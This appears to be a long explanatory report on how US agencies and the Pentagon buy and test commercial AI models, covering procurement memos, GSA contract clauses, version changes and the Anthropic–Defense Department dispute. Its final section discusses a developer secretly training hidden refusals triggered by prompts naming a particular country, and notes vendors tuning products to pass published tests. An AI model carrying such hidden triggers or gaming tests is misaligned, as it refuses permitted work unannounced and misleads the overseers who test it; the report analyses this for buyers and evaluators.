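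A private auditor can test the assistant as configured for this agency, which a national institute won't do. The buyer should ask which version the auditor tested, with what permissions and how many attempts, what the auditor left out, who paid, and who could edit the report. By contrast, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how a company organizes its AI work, so a well-run company with a poor product could hold one.

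### When the system changes after purchase

An acceptance test describes the system on the day of the test. With a hosted model, the developer can change it that night.

Developers commonly offer a model under a dated name, which is supposed to always refer to the same version, and a general name, which switches to the newest version. An integrator that uses the general name gets updates automatically, and its customers may never hear of them. The agency should ask the integrator to use the dated name and to record which version produced each summary.

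A model's behaviour can change even while customers keep calling the same model by the same name. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three such cases, all caused by faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different, longer kind of input. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people using Anthropic's coding tool during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another fault made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

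Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The agency's tests might not have done better. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a run of 50 test files had about a two-in-three chance of missing the faulty servers. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none. The misrouting rate also depended on how customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% of requests for those who used Amazon's cloud service.

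A small regular check would catch larger changes. Suppose the assistant normally fails on 1% of faint scans, and every Monday the agency tests it on 50 drawn at random from its stock, raising an alarm if three or more fail. If nothing is wrong, a false alarm occurs in about 1.4% of weeks, or less than once a year on average. If an update pushes the failure rate to 10%, the first Monday's run has an 89% chance of raising the alarm. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance is about 8%, and the agency will need either many weeks or more scans per week to notice.

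When the agency knows that a new version is coming, it can make a better comparison by running both versions on the same files. Say the old version gets 20 of 600 files wrong and the new one gets 29 wrong. If the agency looks only at the two error rates, 3.3% and 4.8%, the difference could easily be luck. But it can also set aside the files that both versions got right or both got wrong. Suppose the new version corrects 6 of the old mistakes and makes 15 new ones. If the versions were equally good, each of these 21 files would be as likely to favor one as the other, and 15 or more would favor the old version only about 4% of the time. This result is a good reason to delay the switch and read the 15 files, though it doesn't prove that the new version is worse.

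A buyer can delay a change only while the old version exists. Developers retire models to free computers for newer ones, sometimes at fairly short notice. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for companies that buy AI, reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. An integrator has to adapt its product within that time, so its customers may have only the last few days for testing. After the retirement date, the integrator cannot restore the old model, even if a contract requires it.

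The third kind of change is a new feature. In January 2025 Google began including its Gemini AI features, which had previously cost extra, in business subscriptions to Workspace, its email and document service. Customers who had subscribed for email now also had AI that could summarize their messages. If a vendor adds a feature to the benefits agency's system, the agency's old test results may still be correct for the old function but irrelevant to the new one. The agency needs to repeat the search for unrequested capabilities, beginning with what the feature can read. Until then, an administrator should switch the feature off if the vendor permits it.

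The agency's own changes can also alter the error rate as much as a new model can, whether it redesigns the disability form, buys a cheaper scanner or adds a line to the assistant's instructions. The vendor will have no reason to warn anyone about these changes.

### The testing terms in M-25-22

A buyer needs the vendor's cooperation for much of this testing and is most likely to get it before signing. Vought's terms for US civilian agencies differ considerably in strength, depending on the verbs used.

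Before awarding a contract, agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable," test the systems that bidders offer, and they "should" seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, where practicable. After the award, the contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. The vendor must provide the access and time that an independent evaluation needs, and the contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures. These terms give the benefits agency about as much as it could want for its acceptance test.

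The terms about change are weaker. Vought encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor roll back to the previous version if the new one falls short. For new features, Vought says only that agencies "should consider" requiring notice, where relevant. A US agency could therefore follow the memo, test its assistant carefully, and still have no right to notice if the vendor adds a chatbot two months later.

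One reason for the restraint is that a company serving thousands of customers from one hosted model can't easily keep an old version running for each customer who dislikes the new one. Another is that it may need to install a security fix before anyone has time to test it. Neither reason applies to telling customers about a new feature, which takes only an email.

### What GSA's clause adds

In 2026 GSA wrote a standard contract clause for language-model products, with firmer terms on changes to the system. The clause took effect on October 19, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA issued it as a "deviation" from its existing rules, which let the agency act before a formal rulemaking that is still to come. The clause went through two public drafts, and summaries of those drafts are easy to mistake for summaries of the final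 version.

Under the final text, the contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that makes the outputs noticeably more biased, weakens safety guardrails, or degrades performance or truthfulness (as quoted in K. Sophie Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). According to Zava, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, and the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found.

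The agency may therefore receive this notice weeks after a change takes effect. Suppose an update makes the assistant worse on a Monday, the integrator notices three weeks later, and it writes to the agency a week after that. By then the agency has processed 40,000 files with the worse version. If the update raised the error rate by one percentage point, 400 more of those files are wrong. A contractor that never tests its updates may never identify a change, in which case the seven-day notice period never begins. The duty works best with contractors who are already careful, so the agency has good reason to continue its Monday checks.

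The June draft went further, requiring at least 30 days' notice before any planned material change, including a new model or service provider, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). It also required notice of a degradation within seven days of identifying it. Alston & Bird report that vendors at the July hearing called both periods commercially impracticable. The final terms kept the seven-day rule, but neither Will nor Zava lists the 30-day rule among them, so an agency that wants advance notice of every planned change should write it into its own order.

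The final text gives the government a qualified right to try a successor model. The March draft required contractors to provide access to successor models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). By June, contractors only had to make "reasonable efforts" to do so, which another law firm, PilieroMazza, considered far less burdensome. The final clause keeps that qualifier, according to Zava. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government use the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

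Zava argues that an evaluation window is of little use to a buyer without its own test suite. Fifteen days is enough for the benefits agency to test the new model if its 600 files and their answers are ready. If the caseworkers first have to write the answers, the old model will probably be gone before they finish.

The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests. According to Will, it may assess the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. Zava says the tests can cover the system as deployed and configured for its users, which for the benefits agency would mean the real assistant, including its resizer. Zava adds that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for these tests.

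Vendors objected to the secrecy of such tests. Pullin and colleagues explain that under the June draft, the government could test without warning and had to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against the contractor. BSA, a software industry association, asked for widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards".

A vendor can train a product to pass a published test, and a surprise test is harder to prepare for. But testers make mistakes, as OpenAI did when it misconfigured a medical benchmark for its own model, and a vendor can't point out a mistake in a test it has never seen. The government could publish the method and the scoring rules and keep only the test files secret. That works for wrong figures on a form, but not for "ideological content", which nobody has defined. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry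 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors over content they dislike.

All these rights are limited because the integrator sells the assistant but the developer decides when to retire the model. When a third party controls the retirement, Zava notes, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. If the integrator learns of the retirement only in the last week, the benefits agency will have at most a few days to prepare. Before signing, the agency should ask how much notice the developer must give the integrator, and whether the cloud company between them has promised to forward it.

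## What US civilian agencies must ask of AI vendors

Two memos from Russell Vought, the White House budget director, list information that US agencies should get when they buy AI, and GSA's standard contract clause adds other requirements. The memos bind agencies rather than companies, so a vendor doesn't have to provide the information until an agency requests it in a tender or contract. The GSA clause binds the vendor once both sides sign the contract.

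### M-25-22 and high-impact uses

Vought issued M-25-22, the memo with the testing terms, in April 2025. It applies to contracts that agencies have put out for bids since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts they have extended since then. It doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system, such as one for military command or weapons.

Under this memo, the agency must, where practicable, state in the tender whether it expects a high-impact use, such as basing benefit decisions mainly on the AI's output. If it expects one, it must also tell bidders what documentation they will have to provide. Vought's example is a description of the system detailed enough for the agency to complete an AI Impact Assessment, which a companion memo requires for high-impact uses.

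The benefits agency's document assistant is a borderline case of high-impact use, and its classification affects how much the vendor has to document. If officials decide the use isn't high-impact, the memo doesn't require any particular documentation. Officials who underestimate how much caseworkers rely on the summaries will also ask too little about how the summaries go wrong.

Two of the most useful requests are in a footnote to M-25-22 about avoiding dependence on a single vendor. The footnote suggests that agencies favor bidders who document how they developed and tested the model, including their test scripts, and bidders who reveal which subcontractors and integrators they use. The benefits agency could award points for both. But a vendor can forgo those points and withhold the information, and M-25-22 contains no penalty for disclosing too little. The agency can reject the bid, and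 after the award it can use whatever remedies it wrote into the contract.

The memo exempts any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. Agencies decide what counts by considering whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects grammar would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI would not. The document assistant isn't exempt, because AI is its main function. Case-management software made specially for benefits offices probably isn't either, even if its chatbot is a minor feature. The office suite that the same caseworkers use to write to claimants and hold video calls is probably exempt.

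Without some exemption, an agency would need an AI review to renew its email subscription. But neither test covers what the AI can read, even if that includes medical details.

Contractors may also use AI without selling it. If the company that answers an agency's telephones drafts its replies with a chatbot it chose, the agency hasn't acquired an AI system, and most of the memo doesn't apply. Vought tells agencies to consider whether a contract should require the contractor to disclose such use.

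### M-26-04 and its four requests

The second memo, M-26-04, has a narrower purpose but a longer list of questions. Vought issued it on December 11, 2025, to carry out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

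Every solicitation for a language model must now request four things from the vendor:

1. The acceptable use policy, in which the developer usually sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses.
2. A model card, system card or data card.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

A vendor could probably satisfy this list with three links and an email address. The card is the only item likely to contain test results. Vought says cards often include information such as known risks and benchmark scores, but he sets no minimum, so the developer decides what goes into them.

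An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The optional items include:

- training choices that affect accuracy, and any training done outside the United States
- standing instructions on how the model should respond when information is incomplete
- the types of output that filters block
- the methods and results of bias tests, and accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions
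- controls that the customer can set
- changes made by a vendor that isn't the developer, such as fine-tuning, filters and its own standing instructions.

Some of these items would help the benefits agency more than the order's title suggests. A faint figure on a scan is incomplete information, and an assistant that fills it in has failed to acknowledge uncertainty. The agency could ask for the instructions that cover such cases and check whether the integrator included the line about marking unreadable figures. The last item covers work by the integrator that a developer's card can't describe. But it concerns changes to the model's output, and the image resizer changes the input, so an integrator could answer honestly and in full without mentioning the resizer.

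Agencies learn much less from these requests about what else a system can do. Vought tells them to limit additional questions to matters directly relevant to the two principles. A vendor whose system can match faces or find flaws in software can answer every question about truthfulness and neutrality without mentioning either skill. It also doesn't have to say how much more the system could do with better tools or more computing power. The developer may cover these subjects in its card, as Anthropic and OpenAI partly do, but the memo doesn't require it.

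A footnote provides a partial exception: agencies may use the disclosures more broadly to compare bids if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. The benefits agency could announce that it will score bidders on how well they describe what their systems can do beyond summarizing, and then read the system cards for that purpose. It has to decide this before it publishes the solicitation. An official who later finds something alarming in a card can't mark the bidder down for it unless the solicitation included a relevant factor.

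Vought wants agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. A benefits office loses little by this, because its staff couldn't tell what a model can do by reading its weights. He concedes more on purchases through resellers and integrators, where he tells agencies to allow for the developer's willingness to cooperate when they apply the requirements. He doesn't say what agencies should do if the developer refuses.

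M-26-04 is stricter than M-25-22 about embedded AI. It has no exemption for common commercial products, and agencies must request information about language models inside other software they buy. An office suite exempt from M-25-22 could therefore be subject to M-26-04.

It also has a penalty. Agencies should make the disclosure requirements material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But only breaches of the two principles count as violations, so a vendor that didn't disclose face-matching because nobody asked hasn't committed one.

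The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director extends it. Terms already in contracts would presumably survive, but agencies would no longer have to put them into new ones.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA runs catalogues that the whole government orders from, so its contract terms reach agencies that would never draft their own. It first planned to add an AI clause to its main catalogue in March 2026. After companies objected, it extended the comment period to April 3 and took the clause out of that update, according to the lawyers Ramish and Colson. It published a second draft on June 17, explaining in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that the issue was complex enough to need feedback before it acted. GSA published the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19.

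The March column below comes from GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June column comes mostly from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the final column comes from Will's reporting and Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
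| Covers | Contracts for "AI capabilities", undefined | Language models that process government data, unless embedded in common commercial products or incidental to the purchase | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control terms remain, with exceptions for some open models and components |
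| Other companies in the chain | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Clause passes down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to meet both principles | Contractor must ensure that development and monitoring follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
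| Decommissioning costs if the agency terminates for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft would have helped agencies learn what they were buying. It required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of the award, every AI system they used in the work, so the company answering the agency's telephones would have had to disclose its chatbot. A system that worked in several steps had to report which model it had passed a request to and why, which could have shown the benefits agency when a filter sent a claimant's medical file to a weaker model.

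The contractor also had to provide, on request, documentation of known limitations and performance, along with anything else the government needed to evaluate the system's risks. This could have covered unrequested capabilities, but the contractor only had to provide "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". If it had never tested its product on faint scans, it had no results to provide and did not have to run the test.

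Other parts of the draft would have been very hard to comply with. A single component developed abroad would have violated the ban on foreign AI. The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose, and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. At the benefits agency, a vendor policy restricting the subject of suicide could not have stopped the assistant from summarizing the file of a claimant who had attempted it, but the same rule would have removed some of the obstacles to a caseworker misusing the assistant. By June, the licence covered only the purposes of the contract.

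Unless the contracting officer says otherwise, the final clause doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally, so the agency won't learn about the telephone company's chatbot from it. But the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools, some of which M-25-22 exempts.

### Who owes the buyer an answer

The most important change for a buyer trying to learn about capabilities is probably to the flowdown terms. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft would have reached the whole supply chain, including companies with no direct part in the government contract. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that both supplies something for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data.

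For the document assistant, the clause covers the cloud company because it hosts the model and receives the claimants' files. It apparently doesn't cover the developer, because the developer trained the model but never receives the files. Yet the developer's testers are the ones who recorded that the model fills in faint figures, and which instruction fixes this. The clause would cover the developer if the developer hosted the model itself.

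Nvidia had argued for roughly this approach. Its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote in a comment that Will quotes, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This rule makes sense for a clause about protecting data, because a company that never handles a claimant's file can't leak it, but it works badly for finding out what a model can do, because the developer often knows most about that.

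The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The June draft required "due diligence" over the model's developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The new standard sounds more demanding but covers fewer companies. According to Wiley's alert, the contractor uses signed statements from subcontractors and records of its vetting to show compliance, and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The vetting may turn up useful facts about the model, but the contractor has no obvious reason to look for capabilities the agency didn't request while checking who can see the data.

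The clause also distinguishes several kinds of open AI. In a fully open model, the architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all available for public inspection. Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down to fully open models or open-source components, but open-weight models get no such exception. This makes some sense, because a buyer can't inspect unpublished training data. But it's unclear who would receive the terms for an open-weight model. A developer that only publishes a file for others to download handles no government data, so it may not count as a subcontractor.

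Under the remaining "reasonable efforts" standard, the contractor must try to make the model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and the clause keeps the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete. A made-up figure wouldn't by itself prove a breach, since the integrator might still have made reasonable efforts. That would be much harder to argue if the integrator had seen made-up figures in its own trials and hadn't added the one-line instruction. An integrator that had never tested faint scans could at least argue that it didn't know.

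GSA deleted the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, as Will points out, but the contractor must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request. Agencies can find the list in M-26-04, at least until December 2027. A contractor terminated for cause can also owe decommissioning costs, capped at $500,000 on a $2 million order.

### What companies objected to

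GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the government, wanted the agency to withdraw the rule. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had serious complaints about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and about the unbiased AI principles, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

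Trade associations had a strong case on flowdown. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the obligations on open-weight developers "unworkable". ACT (2026), a technology trade association, asked GSA to exclude open-source and open-weight developers that don't host a service. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download can't sign a contract with each user and may never learn that a government office is one of them. GSA's new definition of a subcontractor appears to meet this objection, but it also exempts commercial developers whose models run on another company's cloud, even though they have paying customers and could pass along a test report.

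ACT also wanted the clause to depend on how much government data a model would process and how sensitive it was. GSA didn't go that far. The clause can cover both a chatbot that suggests canteen menus and an assistant that reads medical files if the government submits data to them. A scale based on sensitivity would have let GSA ask little of the chatbot's vendor and more of the medical assistant's.

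Companies and civil liberties groups both objected to the neutrality rules. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the revisions show how unworkable the requirement is, "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much better, but said an official could still use its wording to put political pressure on a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought several terms could still keep technology companies out of government work.

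Protecting the government's data can also keep vendors from learning about failures. The final clause adds a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works. Tillipman, who had proposed a similar test, acknowledged a tension between protecting such information and keeping products good. If the integrator can't freely study the benefits agency's files, it is less likely to notice that the assistant misreports its work on one file in 10,000. The agency may have to find and report such cases itself.

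GSA has explained few of its choices. It told industry that it would consider comments on the March draft but would not issue a formal response. After the final version, a spokesperson told Will that the agency had reduced duplicate burdens, clarified definitions and made the clause more commercially workable. GSA doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so outsiders can only guess why it released developers from the clause.

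### Who reads the answers

These rules depend on someone at the agency being able to understand what the vendor sends. In April 2026, GAO published a review of 13 AI acquisitions at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. GAO examined 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials at the four agencies and the Department of Commerce. The sample wasn't representative. Because the agencies had signed all 44 before M-25-22 existed, the review describes the agencies before the new rules and can't show whether the rules have helped.

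GAO grouped the officials' difficulties into six areas: finding experts, protecting data and intellectual property, slow purchasing procedures, defining requirements and contract terms, testing, and cost. Officials from all five agencies reported a shortage of experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying AI to speed up benefits decisions struggled to decide how to score the bids because it lacked technical expertise. M-25-22 tells agencies to assemble teams with the relevant skills, which an agency without data scientists can't do.

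Slow procurement also makes disclosures less useful. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said some contracts take two years to award. By then the developer may have retired the model described in the bid, and the agency would need a new model card for its replacement.

Buying through an existing contract is faster, but the terms may be worse. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get a tool that helps communities plan for natural disasters, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. It then found that it couldn't require the vendor to keep testing after the award. GSA's clause should help with such problems, since an agency ordering from a catalogue that contains it gets the clause's testing rights without negotiating them.

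GSA's building-maintenance software came with a chatbot that GSA had not requested. GAO observes that agencies can get new features sooner when vendors add them without being asked, but that skipping the usual AI terms raises the risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability.

The newer rules would have only partly changed this. M-25-22 probably exempts the software if it is widely available to the public, because its main purpose is tracking repairs. If the chatbot runs on a language model, M-26-04 would require GSA to request a card and the other three items, provided someone noticed the chatbot before the purchase. GSA's clause wouldn't apply if the government neither required nor used the chatbot, but it might apply if staff began typing government data into it, depending on whether the chatbot counted as a "material feature". None of the three would require the vendor to explain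 what else the chatbot can do.

Agencies could at least warn each other through the shared repository that M-25-22 ordered. But the four agencies told GAO that they weren't ready to contribute lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies didn't require staff to collect them. If the benefits agency discovered the problem with faint scans, another department with similar forms might never hear about it. GAO recommended that each of the four change its policy, and all agreed.

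### The White House accord and its auditors

Agencies may also get information from outside procurement. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

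The six include the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini, the models behind most of the products an agency is likely to buy. An auditor might find that a developer skipped tests it had promised or failed to follow up signs of misbehaviour, which would help the benefits agency decide how far to trust a system card. But the agency would not learn from this how the assistant handles faint scans, and the integrator that chose the image resizer isn't one of the six.

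The agency may not see any of these findings, because the companies hire the auditors and an auditor normally reports to its client. GSA's clause lets an agency request documentation, but only on the unbiased AI principles, which probably don't cover an audit of safety controls. The agency's best chance is to ask in the tender for the auditor's report, or at least for its scope, the model versions it covers and any problems the developer hasn't fixed. The integrator would have to get these from the developer, so the agency should ask early and score bidders on their answers.

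## What armed forces learn about commercial AI models

The civilian rules on buying AI mostly don't cover national security systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the main examples, which are systems used for intelligence activities, used for command and control of military forces, or built into weapons. The definition excludes routine administration, so an army that buys an assistant to answer questions about pay has much the same rights to information as the benefits agency. It loses most of those rights if it buys the same assistant for a headquarters that directs air strikes. M-25-22 doesn't apply to national security systems, and the executive order behind M-26-04 required the budget office to make exceptions for them.

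Some exemption makes sense, because a public tender that described how a targeting tool fails would help an enemy. But the military could protect that information by asking its questions in private. The exemption goes further and removes the requirement to ask them, so the military has to decide which ones it will still ask.

### Private bargains and classified use

By July 2025 the Department of Defense had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. These were "other transaction agreements", which Congress lets certain agencies use instead of ordinary contracts. They aren't governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies have used such agreements to develop more advanced AI.

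Almost everything in such an agreement is negotiable. The department can ask for a developer's internal test reports, and the developer can ask for limits on how the military uses its model. Outsiders can rarely tell what either side got. Even GAO had to choose its defense cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

The developer may also be unable to see the prompts or answers on a classified network, so the armed force can't rely on the developer to spot rare failures and has to collect those cases itself.

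### What the testing rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits these weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before formal development and again before the military fields them. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and must test it again if its behaviour changes. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

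These duties fall on the department. A company that sells it a weapon must provide whatever its contract requires for the tests, but the developer of a language model inside another company's drone may have no contract with the department. The directive also covers only weapons. It probably doesn't cover a tool that ranks intelligence reports for an analyst, because such a tool can influence a strike without selecting or engaging targets.

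For major weapons, federal law requires operational testing before full production, overseen by a director who reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that director's office cut to about half its size. A chat assistant for headquarters staff isn't a major weapon, so testing it falls mostly to the organizations that buy it and to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which publishes testing guidance.

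The court record gives a rare account of this testing. Cloud companies and the department tested each new Claude model that Anthropic had for the military before approving it for operations. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations and only responded to feedback and requests. The department may therefore have known more than Anthropic about how well Claude did military work, although Anthropic knew more about the model's training and its failures elsewhere.

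The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 may produce a common standard. Congress told the department to form a team to write a single framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, testing and documentation, and gave it until June 2027. Congress also ordered security requirements for AI suppliers, covering risks such as tampering and poisoned data. Vendors don't have to disclose anything under either provision until the department turns it into contract terms. The security requirements are mainly about protecting a model, so they would reveal little about what it can do.

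### The memo of October 20

One set of civilian questions has reached the military. On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders guidance on the truth-seeking and neutrality principles in M-26-04. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes the three templates that came with it:

1. A memorandum in which the office that wants the AI selects the transparency requirements for the purchase. This asks nothing of the vendor directly.
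2. Standard wording for the solicitation, which tells vendors what documents they must submit to show that they comply.
3. Contract language for the statement of work, which can hold the winning vendor to those requirements after it signs.

Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that buyers can adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. The vendor's obligation therefore depends heavily on what the buyer selects in the first template. An attachment repeats Vought's point that contractors further from the developer have less information to give, which is a problem for an army that gets its model as part of another company's planning tool.

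Suppose the army staff from the earlier example is buying its brigade planner. An officer who selects the fuller options from M-26-04 could ask which types of output the filters block, and might learn that the planner refuses some questions about weapons. But as in civilian purchases, the two principles give buyers no reason to ask about capabilities they didn't request, or about how easily an enemy can fool the planner with false reports.

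### Anthropic's contract and the two restrictions

In early 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether a developer may tell a military customer where not to use its model. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it signed its agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million.

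The terms for Claude Gov were looser than the commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include similar wording.

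Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. These threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

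Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation, in a letter dated March 3, was narrower than that announcement because the statutes behind it cover government purchases and don't let Hegseth ban a contractor's unrelated business.

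### What each side knew

Much of the dispute was about facts that only one side had. The table draws on the record in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Question | Anthropic | The department |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the model unreliable? | Knew from its training and tests, and explained its view in emails from December 2025 | Had those emails and its own tests |
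| What does the military use it for? | Could not see the prompts | Knew |
| Can Anthropic change or stop a deployed model? | Knew that it could not | Wrote in March 2026 that it might, and later backed away from this |
| Did Anthropic train in refusals that it hasn't disclosed? | Would know about deliberate ones | Could test for them but not rule them out |

Amodei wrote that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance with it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. In January he said Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Buyers should want developers to volunteer such warnings. But the emails, as the court describes them, contain conclusions without error rates. A commander who hears that Claude isn't reliable enough to choose targets can't compare it with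 a tired human operator without error rates for both.

Anthropic based the surveillance restriction partly on reliability and partly on the argument that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That argument may well be right, but it is a judgement about law and politics, where a developer has no special knowledge.

The department had known about both restrictions since it began using Claude Gov. But it could not know how Anthropic would interpret them in a borderline case, such as a system that shoots down incoming drones faster than a person can approve each shot.

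Anthropic knew much less about how agencies used Claude. Its policy was only a contractual promise, with no technical means of enforcement. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out through press reports.

One incident shows how badly this arrangement could work for both sides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. The department took a secondhand remark as a sign that Anthropic might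 interfere, and the company could not see how the military was using Claude.

On the third question, the department made a claim it could have checked. In a four-page memo of March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour mid-operation, and that the model might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In May the department was still arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model doesn't change by itself and that the company can't access it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new one, which the department would test first. The department could probably have settled this before the designation by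 sending a written question to the companies that host Claude for the military.

### The fear of hidden refusals

The department's fallback argument, which was harder to dismiss, was that Anthropic could secretly change the model's behaviour before delivery to suit its own moral and policy views. Nobody can list a model's refusals by reading its parameters, so the department would have to find them by testing.

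A large enough test would probably reveal refusals that occur at random, even rare ones. But if the developer trained the model to refuse only when a prompt names a particular country, even a large test will miss this unless one of its prompts names that country.

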